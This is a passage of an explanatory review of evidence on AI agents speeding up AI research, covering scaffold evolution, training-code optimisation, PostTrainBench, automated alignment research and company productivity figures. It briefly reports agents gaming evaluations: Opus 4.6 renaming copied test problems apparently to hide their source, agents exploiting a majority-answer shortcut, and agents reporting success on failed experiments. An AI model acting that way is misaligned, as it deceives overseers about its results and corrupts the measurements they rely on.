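Changing the model can achieve as much as rewriting the scaffold. On Polyglot, 80 iterations of scaffold rewriting raised o3-mini's score from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent, while putting Claude 3.5 Sonnet into the starting agent gave 32.0 per cent. On SWE-bench, the scaffold mattered more. Rewriting it added 30 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score, and moving the evolved scaffold to Claude 3.7 Sonnet added about 10 more.

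### Better scaffolds or more attempts?

Evolving a scaffold also gives the system many attempts at the same tasks, which can raise the score even if the scaffold is no better. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared scaffold evolution with simply trying again. It gave each method five rounds on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and averaged the results over three models. In one setting, the agents had no tests to check their work. In the other, tests gave feedback and identified any successful attempt.

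| Method | Without tests | With tests |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt with the original scaffold | 68.2% | 67.6% |
| Five independent attempts | 72.3% | 82.0% |
| Five attempts, each revising the last | 69.3% | 87.1% |
| One scaffold evolved for all tasks | 67.4% | 79.0% |
| Scaffold rewritten separately for each task | 71.8% | 85.6% |

Repeated attempts did best in both settings. A reusable scaffold could still be worth having if it made later single attempts more successful, since the search for it is run only once. But even with tests to guide the search, the evolved scaffold solved 69.7 per cent of tasks in one attempt, 2 percentage points more than the original. The search lasted only five rounds, so this is better evidence against quick gains than against slow ones.

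Long games were an exception. When the system rewrote its scaffold for each game, it scored 80 per cent higher than repeated revision on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive games, and 11 per cent higher on another set of games. Wang and colleagues suggest that rewriting helps there because the games are hard, have unfamiliar rules and give detailed feedback along the way.

### More reliable or more capable?

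Like reinforcement learning, a better scaffold may only make a model more reliable at tasks it can already solve. Researchers can again check this by measuring coverage, the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Raising p from 10 to 50 per cent makes a single attempt five times as likely to succeed, but it barely changes coverage at 64 attempts, because at least one success is already almost certain when p is 10 per cent.

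In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to scaffolds from Meta-Harness. On LawBench, where the model predicts criminal charges, the new scaffold raised GPT-OSS-20B's single-attempt score by 25 points, to 16 points above that of the much larger GPT-OSS-120B with the original scaffold. With 64 attempts, the gain shrank to 3 points and the larger model led by 60 per cent to 56. Out of 100 tasks, the smaller model solved seven with the new scaffold that it had not solved with the original, and failed four that it had.

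It can also build in assumptions that fail elsewhere. The same scaffold sometimes used a prompt that allows several answers, which suits cases with several charges. On a banking benchmark that requires exactly one answer, this made otherwise correct responses wrong. Coverage after 64 attempts fell by 6 to 11 points on all three new benchmarks.

Scaffolds help more when the model can look things up or act. One question in HotpotQA, a test that requires facts from several documents, was about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold repeated the question as its second search and never found the right page in 128 attempts. With the same weights, the evolved scaffold searched for the person it had just identified, found the page 125 times and answered correctly 122 times.

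### Will scaffold improvement plateau?

A scaffold can rearrange, repeat and check a model's work, but the model still makes each judgment with the same weights. On the hard HotpotQA questions, an 8-billion-weight model did worse than a 32-billion-weight one with all 40 scaffolds from one search. A further search that concentrated on hard questions raised the smaller model's single-attempt score to 59.3 per cent, almost equal to the larger model's 59.5. But the share of questions it answered correctly at least once in 128 attempts stayed at 73 per cent, compared with 78 for the larger model. Judging by the percentages, there were only 41 hard questions, so the remaining gap is two questions, which is weak evidence of a firm limit.

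The model also limits the search for better scaffolds. STOP improved its scaffolds with GPT-4 but made them worse with weaker models. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tested five frontier models as scaffold optimisers, found that the choice of model affected results more than the choice of coding scaffold the model worked through. If that holds generally, improving an agent's scaffold helps the next round of improvement less than replacing its model does.

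Three things could delay a plateau or raise it. The first is external memory. Chen and colleagues note that changes to a scaffold can accumulate indefinitely, while a revised answer lasts only until the task ends. A system with fixed weights can build up stored knowledge over time, provided the model can find and use it.

Scaffolds also improve by using more inference compute. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents learned to make several attempts and have a model choose the best, and its better agents generally cost more to run. Such improvements are useful to a company with spare chips. But in a software loop where the number of chips is fixed, the company can run only a fifth as many agents if each needs five times the compute.

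The strongest reply is that the weights needn't stay fixed for long. A developer can train the next model on the evolved scaffold's successes, so that the model learns to do alone what once required the scaffold, and then start a new search. Kim and colleagues argue that coverage matters most for this, because even rare successes on previously unsolved tasks provide new training material. The LawBench scaffold would have supplied few such successes. Interactive tasks look more promising. On the hard tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, coverage rose from 83 per cent to between 89 and 92 per cent.

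On this evidence, rewriting a scaffold seems more likely to give a limited gain, available again with each new model, than to start a loop that can sustain itself. But most of the searches were short, and none tested the whole cycle of evolving a scaffold, training the model on its successes and evolving the scaffold again.

A better experiment would fix both the weights and the inference compute per task, run the search for hundreds of rounds, and test each generation on fresh tasks. At intervals, researchers would also have an early agent and the latest one each try to improve the original scaffold on the same budget. If scaffolds plateau, scores on fresh tasks would level off and the latest agent's lead over the early one would stop growing. If improvements compound, that lead would keep growing. Erasing some agents' memory between rounds would show how much of the gain depends on memory.

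To test the reply about training, researchers could train one copy of the model on successes from the evolved scaffold and another on the same number of successes from the original, then restart the search with each copy. If the search reached a higher plateau with the first copy, the evolved scaffold would have contributed something that training on successes from the original could not.

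## Trials of AI agents that do AI research and train models

In the scaffold experiments, agents improved the programs they run in. Building a better model also takes faster training code, well-chosen training data and new methods. Researchers have tested agents on all three since 2025, and the agents have done best on tasks where a program could score every attempt.

### Faster code

Novikov and colleagues at Google introduced AlphaEvolve in 2025. It searches for better programs much as the Darwin Gödel Machine searches for better agents. It keeps a population of programs, and Gemini models change some of the better ones. An evaluator, which the user typically provides, then scores the new versions (*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025).

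*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) reports that Google used AlphaEvolve to make a kernel used in training Gemini 23 per cent faster and to recover 0.7 per cent of its worldwide compute by scheduling jobs better. Google reported that the faster kernel cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

This is a feedback loop, since Gemini models reduced Gemini's training time, but the gain is small. The two figures imply that the kernel took only about 5 per cent of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. If efficiency triples every year, a 1 per cent saving equals about three days of progress.

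These gains are relative to Google's existing code, so they don't show what its engineers could have achieved with the same money. People also have to define the problem. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months working out which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions.

### The expenditure horizon

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared what agents and human researchers achieve with the same budget. It defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which both achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the researchers on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

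METR estimated how much work it takes to gain speed in the NanoGPT speedrun, where contestants had already cut training time about thirtyfold. Two leading contestants estimated that six of their records had taken about 14 hours of work for each 1 per cent of speed gained. A language model's estimates for all the recent records, scaled up to match the contestants' estimates, gave about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, METR put the cost of a 1 per cent gain at roughly $2,500. That cost hardly changed while contestants cut the training time from 3 minutes to 1.5. In the Jones model, this would mean a β near zero, with ideas getting no harder to find, but METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

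Six models then each worked alone for up to five days, with $10,000 to spend and access to 32 H100 chips. They started from the record of March 2026, a training run of 85.56 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up on retesting. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Opus 4.8 gained the most, about 1.5 per cent, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1 per cent. At METR's price, $10,000 of human labour would have bought a gain of about 4 per cent.

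The horizons depend heavily on the estimated price of human work:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The agents also worked differently from people. In most runs, 70 to 90 per cent of their spending went on experiments. The two human contestants had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on chips and set about 25 records between them. One said he had been held back by a lack of ideas, not compute. METR blames its own set-up for much of the agents' waste, but doubts that cheaper experiments would have raised the largest speed-up the agents found.

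The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 60 per cent of Opus 4.8's gain and 50 per cent of GPT-5.5's. He liked a faster data loader that GPT-5.5 wrote after studying its own timing logs. He rejected tricks such as freezing part of the network just before it reached the target loss. He described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs" and said they would be less useful in other models.

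The trial tested agents working alone, so it doesn't show how much they help a human contestant. The horizons could be too short because earlier AI systems had already contributed to the starting record. They could also be too long if developers had trained their models on the speedrun.

### The apple-picking model

If an agent can beat a researcher on a budget of $1,000, a company might expect to get twice the gain by running it twice. Cunningham and Shetty use a simple model to explain why it wouldn't. Possible improvements are apples on a tree. People can reach all of them, but the agent can reach only the share λ that hangs low enough. (This is not the λ of the Jones model.) The share of apples left on the tree is

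apples remaining = λ · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and on agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick.

Suppose the agent can reach 40 per cent of the apples and finds them five times as fast as people do for the same money (λ = 0.4, r_H = 1, r_A = 5):

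| Spending | Picked by people alone | Picked by the agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 16% |
| 0.44 | 36% | 36% |
| 1 | 63% | 40% |
| 2 | 86% | 40% |

The expenditure horizon in this example is 0.44. But a company that can use both the agent and people should switch to people sooner, at about 0.2, because by then people find as many apples per additional dollar as the agent does. The agent has by then picked a quarter of the apples. People then progress at the same proportional rate as before, but from a better starting point.

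In this model, progress depends on which improvements remain, and each new agent brings a jump but not a lasting acceleration. The growth models in earlier sections can't produce this pattern because they describe the state of the technology with a single number, so a shallow improvement counts the same as a deep one.

Evidence from small training runs fits the model fairly well. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent work for two days on his program nanochat. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together reduced the training time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 per cent. METR's agents gained much less in five days on the speedrun, which many people had already optimised. Cunningham and Shetty also describe two speedrun records set with AI help, with improvements of 1.2 and 0.9 per cent. Both used standard techniques, such as replacing slow loops with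 library calls. By comparison, the Muon optimiser, which humans invented, cut training time by 21 per cent.

METR's newest agents fit the model less well. It predicts that their gains should stop, but gains from GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 kept growing by roughly the same amount with each doubling of the budget, into the thousands of dollars. The gain per extra dollar therefore fell steeply but did not reach zero. It is also uncertain how much work the agents can do. Cunningham and Shetty put it at about a week of professional work in one place and about a month in another, while METR's best horizon corresponds to only 22 hours.

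Agents could still sustain an acceleration if the improvements they find let the next generation find harder ones. Suppose each extra unit of reach gives access to f new improvements, and each improvement adds b units to the next model's reach. The process sustains itself if f · b is above 1. With 10 improvements per unit and 0.08 units from each, the product is 0.8, and progress fades unless people keep contributing. Nobody has measured either number. Cunningham and Shetty expect pretraining to have fewer easy improvements than prompts and scaffolds, because testing a change at full scale is slow and expensive.

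### Training a model in ten hours

In *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026), agents carry out a whole stage of model development. Each agent receives a small pretrained model, a benchmark to improve on, one H100 chip, internet access and ten hours. It gets no training data or starting code. It may not train on the test questions or submit a different model, and an AI judge checks for both. Pairing each of four pretrained models with each of seven benchmarks gives 28 tasks.

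The human baseline is the models' official versions, which their developers post-trained and released. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest average of the agents, at 23.2 per cent, compared with 51.1 per cent for the official versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about six months earlier, scored 9.9 per cent.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Untrained, with examples in the prompt | Trained by Opus 4.6 | Official version |
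|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using software functions | 1.5% | 1.7% | 75.9% | 85.0% |
| School arithmetic | 20.4% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 87.0% |
| Programming | 12.8% | 31.5% | 24.7% | 71.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 8.5% | 22.6% | 25.5% | 36.2% |
| Competition mathematics | 1.7% | 5.1% | 5.0% | 29.2% |
| Health advice | 9.5% | 19.1% | 18.8% | 43.3% |
| Creative writing | 1.3% | 7.2% | 7.8% | 70.2% |
| Weighted average | 7.5% | 18.1% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

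Most of the early progress on this benchmark may be less impressive than it looks, because an untrained model often knows an answer but gives it in the wrong format. A few examples in the prompt fix much of this without any training. The models Opus 4.6 trained scored only 5 points higher than untrained models given such examples, and the whole lead came from tasks that involve calling software functions. On programming and arithmetic, they scored lower than the untrained models with examples.

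Agents beat the official versions in three cases. For example, GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89 per cent at using software functions, compared with 67 per cent for Google's own version. But Google was training a general assistant, while the agent could sacrifice the model's other abilities to raise one score. The result shows that an agent can specialise a model with few resources, but it doesn't show that an agent can replace the team that made the general one.

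The agents rarely experimented with methods. All of them relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and changed the data and settings between attempts. Only Claude agents tried reinforcement learning, and Opus 4.6 did so in 3 per cent of tasks. The judge found 23 violations, 12 of them in Opus 4.6's 84 runs. In one, Opus 4.6 renamed functions in copied test problems, apparently to hide where they came from. Flagged runs received the untrained model's score, but the judge may have missed other violations.

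Newer models have narrowed the gap. In tests with one of the four pretrained models, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports an average score of 36.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.8 for Opus 4.8, compared with 44.8 for the official version. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore closed about four fifths of the gap between the pretrained model and its official version, while Opus 4.6 had closed about a third across all four models. GPT-5.6 Sol came close to the official version on science and arithmetic but scored only 13.6 on creative writing, against 49.2 for the official version.

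Some of this progress may now come from practice on tasks like the benchmark's. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that raise PostTrainBench scores by organising the agent's data search and training steps. It also generates new post-training tasks that developers can use to train models to do post-training. Such training would help a software loop directly, but it makes the benchmark a weaker guide to research skills that have no practice tasks.

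### Research with a score

Anthropic has tested agents on alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave them an open problem: how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. They scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovers:

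gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (student trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

If the weak teacher were right 60 per cent of the time and a student trained on correct labels were right 80 per cent of the time, a student that reached 70 per cent would score 0.5.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running on Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five more days. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000 for 800 agent-hours. If the two researchers worked eight-hour days, their time would have cost almost as much at METR's wage, so the agents didn't have a much bigger budget. But the researchers only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit as many answers for scoring as they liked.

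The results carried over unevenly. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming data, but another failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they hadn't adapted the method well enough, but also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they were found on.

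The agents also found a shortcut on the mathematics data. They noticed that the most common answer to a problem was often correct, so they could score well without learning anything about weak supervision. The researchers caught this and used a different dataset for the main experiment. Without human review, an automated system might have counted the shortcut as a discovery.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) widened the test to ten faults, such as deception, sycophancy and obeying malicious instructions hidden in a document. For each fault, five Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and could see one another's scores. Each method they proposed got about 30 minutes of training on one H200 chip. They couldn't copy answers from a stronger model, and the evaluator disqualified methods that clearly damaged general ability.

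The best method for each fault closed part of the gap to a perfect score, from 26 per cent for sycophancy to 96 per cent for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). For all ten faults, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains persisted in models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. These results are stronger evidence of generalisation than the April study's, although the largest model had only 14 billion weights.

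For comparison, 28 alignment researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience contributed 30 ideas, spending up to eight hours on each. On average, the agents overtook the best human ideas after six hours. But the researchers never saw a score and couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents tried between 44 and 221 methods for each fault. Many scored attempts beat one careful proposal in this study, but it didn't test whether agents have better ideas than people who can also test and revise theirs.

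The two studies also seem to differ on how much direction agents need. In the April study, agents that were each assigned a different starting direction improved faster and had higher final scores than agents left to choose, most of which soon settled on a few approaches. In the August study, starting from a researcher's idea gave no benefit. The August agents were more capable, but they also had a shared literature survey and a leaderboard, so the difference may come from the set-up.

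One experiment in the August study comes closer to AI training a frontier model. Agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 post-trained an early version of Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples, and the resulting model's scores on the ten faults approached those of the released model. The study didn't test the other goals of alignment training, and the agents started from a model that Anthropic had already built.

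### Research without a score

Open research has no leaderboard. Someone has to decide which question to ask, which experiment would answer it and whether the answer is convincing.

Trehan and Chopra (2026) tried four times to produce a complete machine-learning paper with a team of agents. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation, and a conference for AI-written research accepted the paper from the fourth. The agents tended to move to simpler methods when the planned one proved difficult, and to report success when an experiment had clearly failed. The study had no human team for comparison, and newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

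Acceptance at a conference is a weak test of whether agents can sustain a research programme. Chan and colleagues cite another automated system whose paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, but they call it an early proof of concept. They also report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. Debugging research is harder than fixing a program that crashes, because a training run can finish without an error message and still give a misleading result.

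Agents can now take over much of the work of tuning code, preparing data, running fine-tuning experiments and trying many variants of a method, if people provide a sound metric and check for cheating. This could speed up AI research considerably even if agents never choose a good research question. But Cunningham and colleagues point out that if agents lack research taste, the supply of human researchers can become the bottleneck, and giving the agents more compute then has diminishing returns.

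Agents have been tested least on long experiments. A speedrun attempt takes under two minutes, the August agents' training runs took half an hour and the April agents' took less than two hours, so an agent could recover quickly from a bad choice. Feedback is slower in PostTrainBench. In one run, Opus 4.5 had ten hours but started a training job that needed almost fifteen. The job timed out after nearly six hours, and the agent had to start again with a tenth of the data. It still raised the model's programming score from 0 to 37 per cent. When Rank and colleagues gave agents 20 hours, many stopped before using ten. A frontier training run can last three months, and none of these trials shows whether an agent could plan one, notice early that it was going wrong and decide whether to stop it.

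## Measurements from inside AI companies

The trials tested agents on tasks that researchers had set up. AI companies can also see how much of their daily work is done by agents, and in 2026 they began to publish some of the figures. The easiest figures to collect, such as lines of code, are the weakest evidence of whether AI is speeding up progress.

### Code, agent hours and experiments

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). This share includes only lines that the company can trace to Claude. It is probably an undercount, because the tracing has gaps and people didn't write all of the remaining lines. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

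The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked fewer hours than people. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices customers pay, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. These figures count everyone in the research organisation as a researcher, including managers. The ratio of agent to human work measures how long agents run, so 3.1 days of agent work may produce less than 3.1 days of human work. For example, a researcher can set several agents to work on the same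 problem and discard most of the results.

The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI also reached a record in August 2026. Experiment counts are a closer measure of research progress than code output, but OpenAI's compute had grown significantly, so its researchers might have run more experiments even without agents.

### Why more code need not mean faster progress

Speeding up one step of a process helps only in proportion to the time that step takes, a rule known in computing as Amdahl's law. Suppose writing code takes 30 per cent of the time needed to turn an idea into a better model. If AI makes coding eight times as fast, the whole process becomes only 1.36 times as fast. Even instant coding would make it only 1.43 times as fast.

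At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck once engineers merged more code, and staff now come up with far more ideas than the company can pursue.

The additional code may also be worth less than the code people wrote before. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic says this work would not otherwise have happened. If the company would never have spent four years of an engineer's time on the fixes, they were worth less to it than four years of an engineer's usual work.

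Agents can relieve a bottleneck without adding much code. At OpenAI, several teams that held sessions to help researchers fix broken experiments have seen attendance fall, and one team has stopped holding them.

### Who makes the research decisions?

Anthropic has tested whether Claude models could have made better decisions than its researchers. It selected 129 moments from real working sessions in early 2026 when a researcher was about to take a detour. Each model was given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

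The test favours the models because Anthropic chose moments when the person went wrong. In another 127 moments, when the person's next step was already good, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. If those two rates held generally, a model would win more than half the time only if more than two thirds of researchers' decisions were mistakes. The improvement between models is therefore more informative than the 64 per cent win rate.

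Claude is much better at carrying out decisions. Its success rate on open-ended coding tasks reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. However, Claude also judged the results, and the mix of tasks may have changed.

OpenAI's agents still need a lot of steering. In more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's categories of research work, high-level planning made up a minimal share, although every category had grown since January.

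The broadest of these measures is Anthropic's index of how much of its AI R&D work Claude "leads" with only high-level supervision. The index stood at 26 per cent in August, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and those models may share some of Claude's blind spots.

Claude's share of tasks can rise without people doing less or research going faster. Suppose every task counts equally and people keep leading 100 tasks a month. If Claude takes on 35 tasks a month that nobody would otherwise have done, its share rises from zero to 26 per cent. How much this speeds up research depends on how valuable those 35 tasks are.

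### What staff say about their own productivity

Companies also ask their researchers how much AI helps. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true uplift was somewhat lower.

Other surveys and trials give good reason to think so. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey from the same year in which technical workers reported gains ranging from 1.4 to 2 times, but in a 2025 METR trial with experienced open-source developers, AI tools reduced productivity. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the sample size and the framing of the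 questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

By October, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated in informal Slack polls that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR considered these polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

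### Has the pace of progress changed?

METR also tried to measure the pace of progress at Anthropic directly, and published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Over 11 weeks, its researchers examined data on compute and staffing and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees.

The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that the pace on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, according to its conclusions quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards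 Potential RSI in 2027*.

Anthropic had published lower estimates in its models' system cards. It estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks earlier, and 1.7 times in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher than the one in the Haiku card because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

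METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. If the pace is 1.9 times what it was, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times.

Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of capability, and attributed it to reasoning models. A new training method, such as the one behind these models, can change the trend even if people do all the research. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role at Anthropic in late 2025. It also says that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is.

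The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests. METR warns that the index could exaggerate the real improvement because its tasks are easy to check. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index contains more agentic and coding tasks than Epoch's, which depends more on difficult mathematics. He pays more attention to Anthropic's because he thinks those skills matter more for starting a feedback loop. The same emphasis makes Anthropic's index a weaker guide to progress in other kinds of work.

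Outsiders can't check most of the evidence. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of what METR found most informative, with the stated aim of not speeding up other developers. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledges that this makes METR's work harder to check. He agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says it is hard to know exactly how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

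Even a confirmed doubling would not establish a self-sustaining acceleration, because frontier companies have added staff and chips every year. Anthropic staff also told METR that AI mainly helps people with research and makes few fully autonomous contributions. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it isn't confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

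### What the spending shows

A company's spending is a clue to what limits its research. If it divides its budget efficiently, the last dollar spent on staff adds as much to research as the last dollar spent on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues show that each input's share of spending then equals its elasticity. Ho and Whitfill used the same reasoning to give labour a weight of one third.

Experiments used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, according to one estimate. This share seems typical, since later studies found similar ratios at Chinese AI companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training a frontier model.

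If staff account for a third of research effort and the supply of experiments stays the same, a fourfold rise in staff output increases total effort by a factor of only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. A twelvefold rise increases it by a factor of 2.3. That is close to the doubling METR measured, so employees' reports of large personal gains could be compatible with a much smaller effect on the company. But the polls are so unreliable that the match may be a coincidence. Spending shares also reflect what companies believe about their inputs, and those beliefs may be wrong.

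Agents now compete with experiments for chips. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. To grow that much, the share must have started at 1 per cent or less, and it could still be small. A rise from 0.05 to 5 per cent would fit OpenAI's statement.

An episode in August suggests that OpenAI's researchers had plenty of other uses for their chips. The company restricted work on its most capable model, Astra, for security reasons, and the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59 per cent in a week. Within the same week, researchers had put about 85 per cent of that capacity back into use on other models.

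### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues use some of these figures to estimate whether the software loop can sustain an acceleration. They multiply the returns to research, the effect of algorithmic efficiency on capability, and the effect of capability on research productivity. The loop sustains itself if the product is above 1.

They set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the second number, they compare the ECI scores of existing models with their training compute, which gives a slope of 6.5, so doubling compute adds about 4.5 points (6.5 × ln 2). They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same.

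With returns of 1, progress speeds up only if each doubling of efficiency more than doubles research effort. Since a doubling of efficiency is worth 4.5 points, each point has to add about 15 per cent to research productivity:

gain needed per point = 1 / (1 × 6.5) ≈ 0.15

To estimate the actual gain, they take the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported. They spread it over the 16 ECI points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI helped engineers at all, and Claude Opus 4.8:

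gain observed per point = ln(4) / 16 ≈ 0.09

(The second result uses a logarithm because both are continuous growth rates.) The loop therefore has a little over half the strength it needs. This figure is very rough. The staff were rating Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8, so the 16 points don't quite match the uplift. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say the most uncertain link is how much algorithmic progress speeds up as models improve.

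Changing one input at a time shows how easily the answer could move:

| Change | Gain needed per point | Gain observed per point |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 9% |
| Software improves 10 times a year, not 3 | 7% | 9% |
| Software improves 2 times a year | 24% | 9% |
| Better algorithms add half as many points | 31% | 9% |
| Staff uplift is 2 times, not 4 | 15% | 4% |
| Staff account for a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
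| All the uplift came in the last 8 points | 15% | 17% |

A different estimate of software progress alone can reverse the result. With research effort still tripling each year, the loop would sustain itself if software improved more than about sevenfold a year, and published estimates of sixfold and tenfold fall on either side of that threshold. For a given rate of software progress, faster growth in research effort implies lower returns to research. If agents took 5 per cent of research spending while the compute they used grew 100-fold in six months, total research effort would be growing about 4.5-fold a year. If software still only tripled each year, the returns would fall to 0.73 and the gain needed would rise to 21 per cent.

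Better algorithms may also add fewer points than the slope implies, because the calibration leaves out scale dependence.

The two rows on staff imply a weaker loop. Both corrections are probably needed to some extent, because the fourfold figure is likely too high and covers only human labour, while the calibration applies it to all research effort. With a twofold uplift and staff at a third of research effort, the observed gain falls to about 1.4 per cent per point, a tenth of the gain the loop requires.

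The last row supports the opposite conclusion. The 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, but a loop depends on what the next model adds. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

Taken at face value, the October polls show productivity doubling between Mythos 5 and the newest internal model. That would meet the 15 per cent threshold if the two models were less than 4.5 ECI points apart, or less than 1.5 points if staff account for only a third of research effort. But the polls are too weak to establish this. Cunningham and colleagues propose a randomised trial to measure the effect of extra capability on productivity. A company could run one by giving some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, then comparing how much each group improved its algorithms.

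## The record on chips, factories and power

The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues leaves out hardware. AI already helps engineers design chips, but factories have to make the chips and data centres have to install them before anyone can use them to train a model, and somebody has to pay for all of it.

### Which design steps AI speeds up

Engineers first choose a chip's architecture, including how many arithmetic units it has and how they share memory. They then describe the circuits in code and verify, mostly by simulation, that the circuits work as intended. Software turns the code into logic gates. In the layout stage, engineers position the parts on the chip, connect them with wires and check that signals arrive on time.

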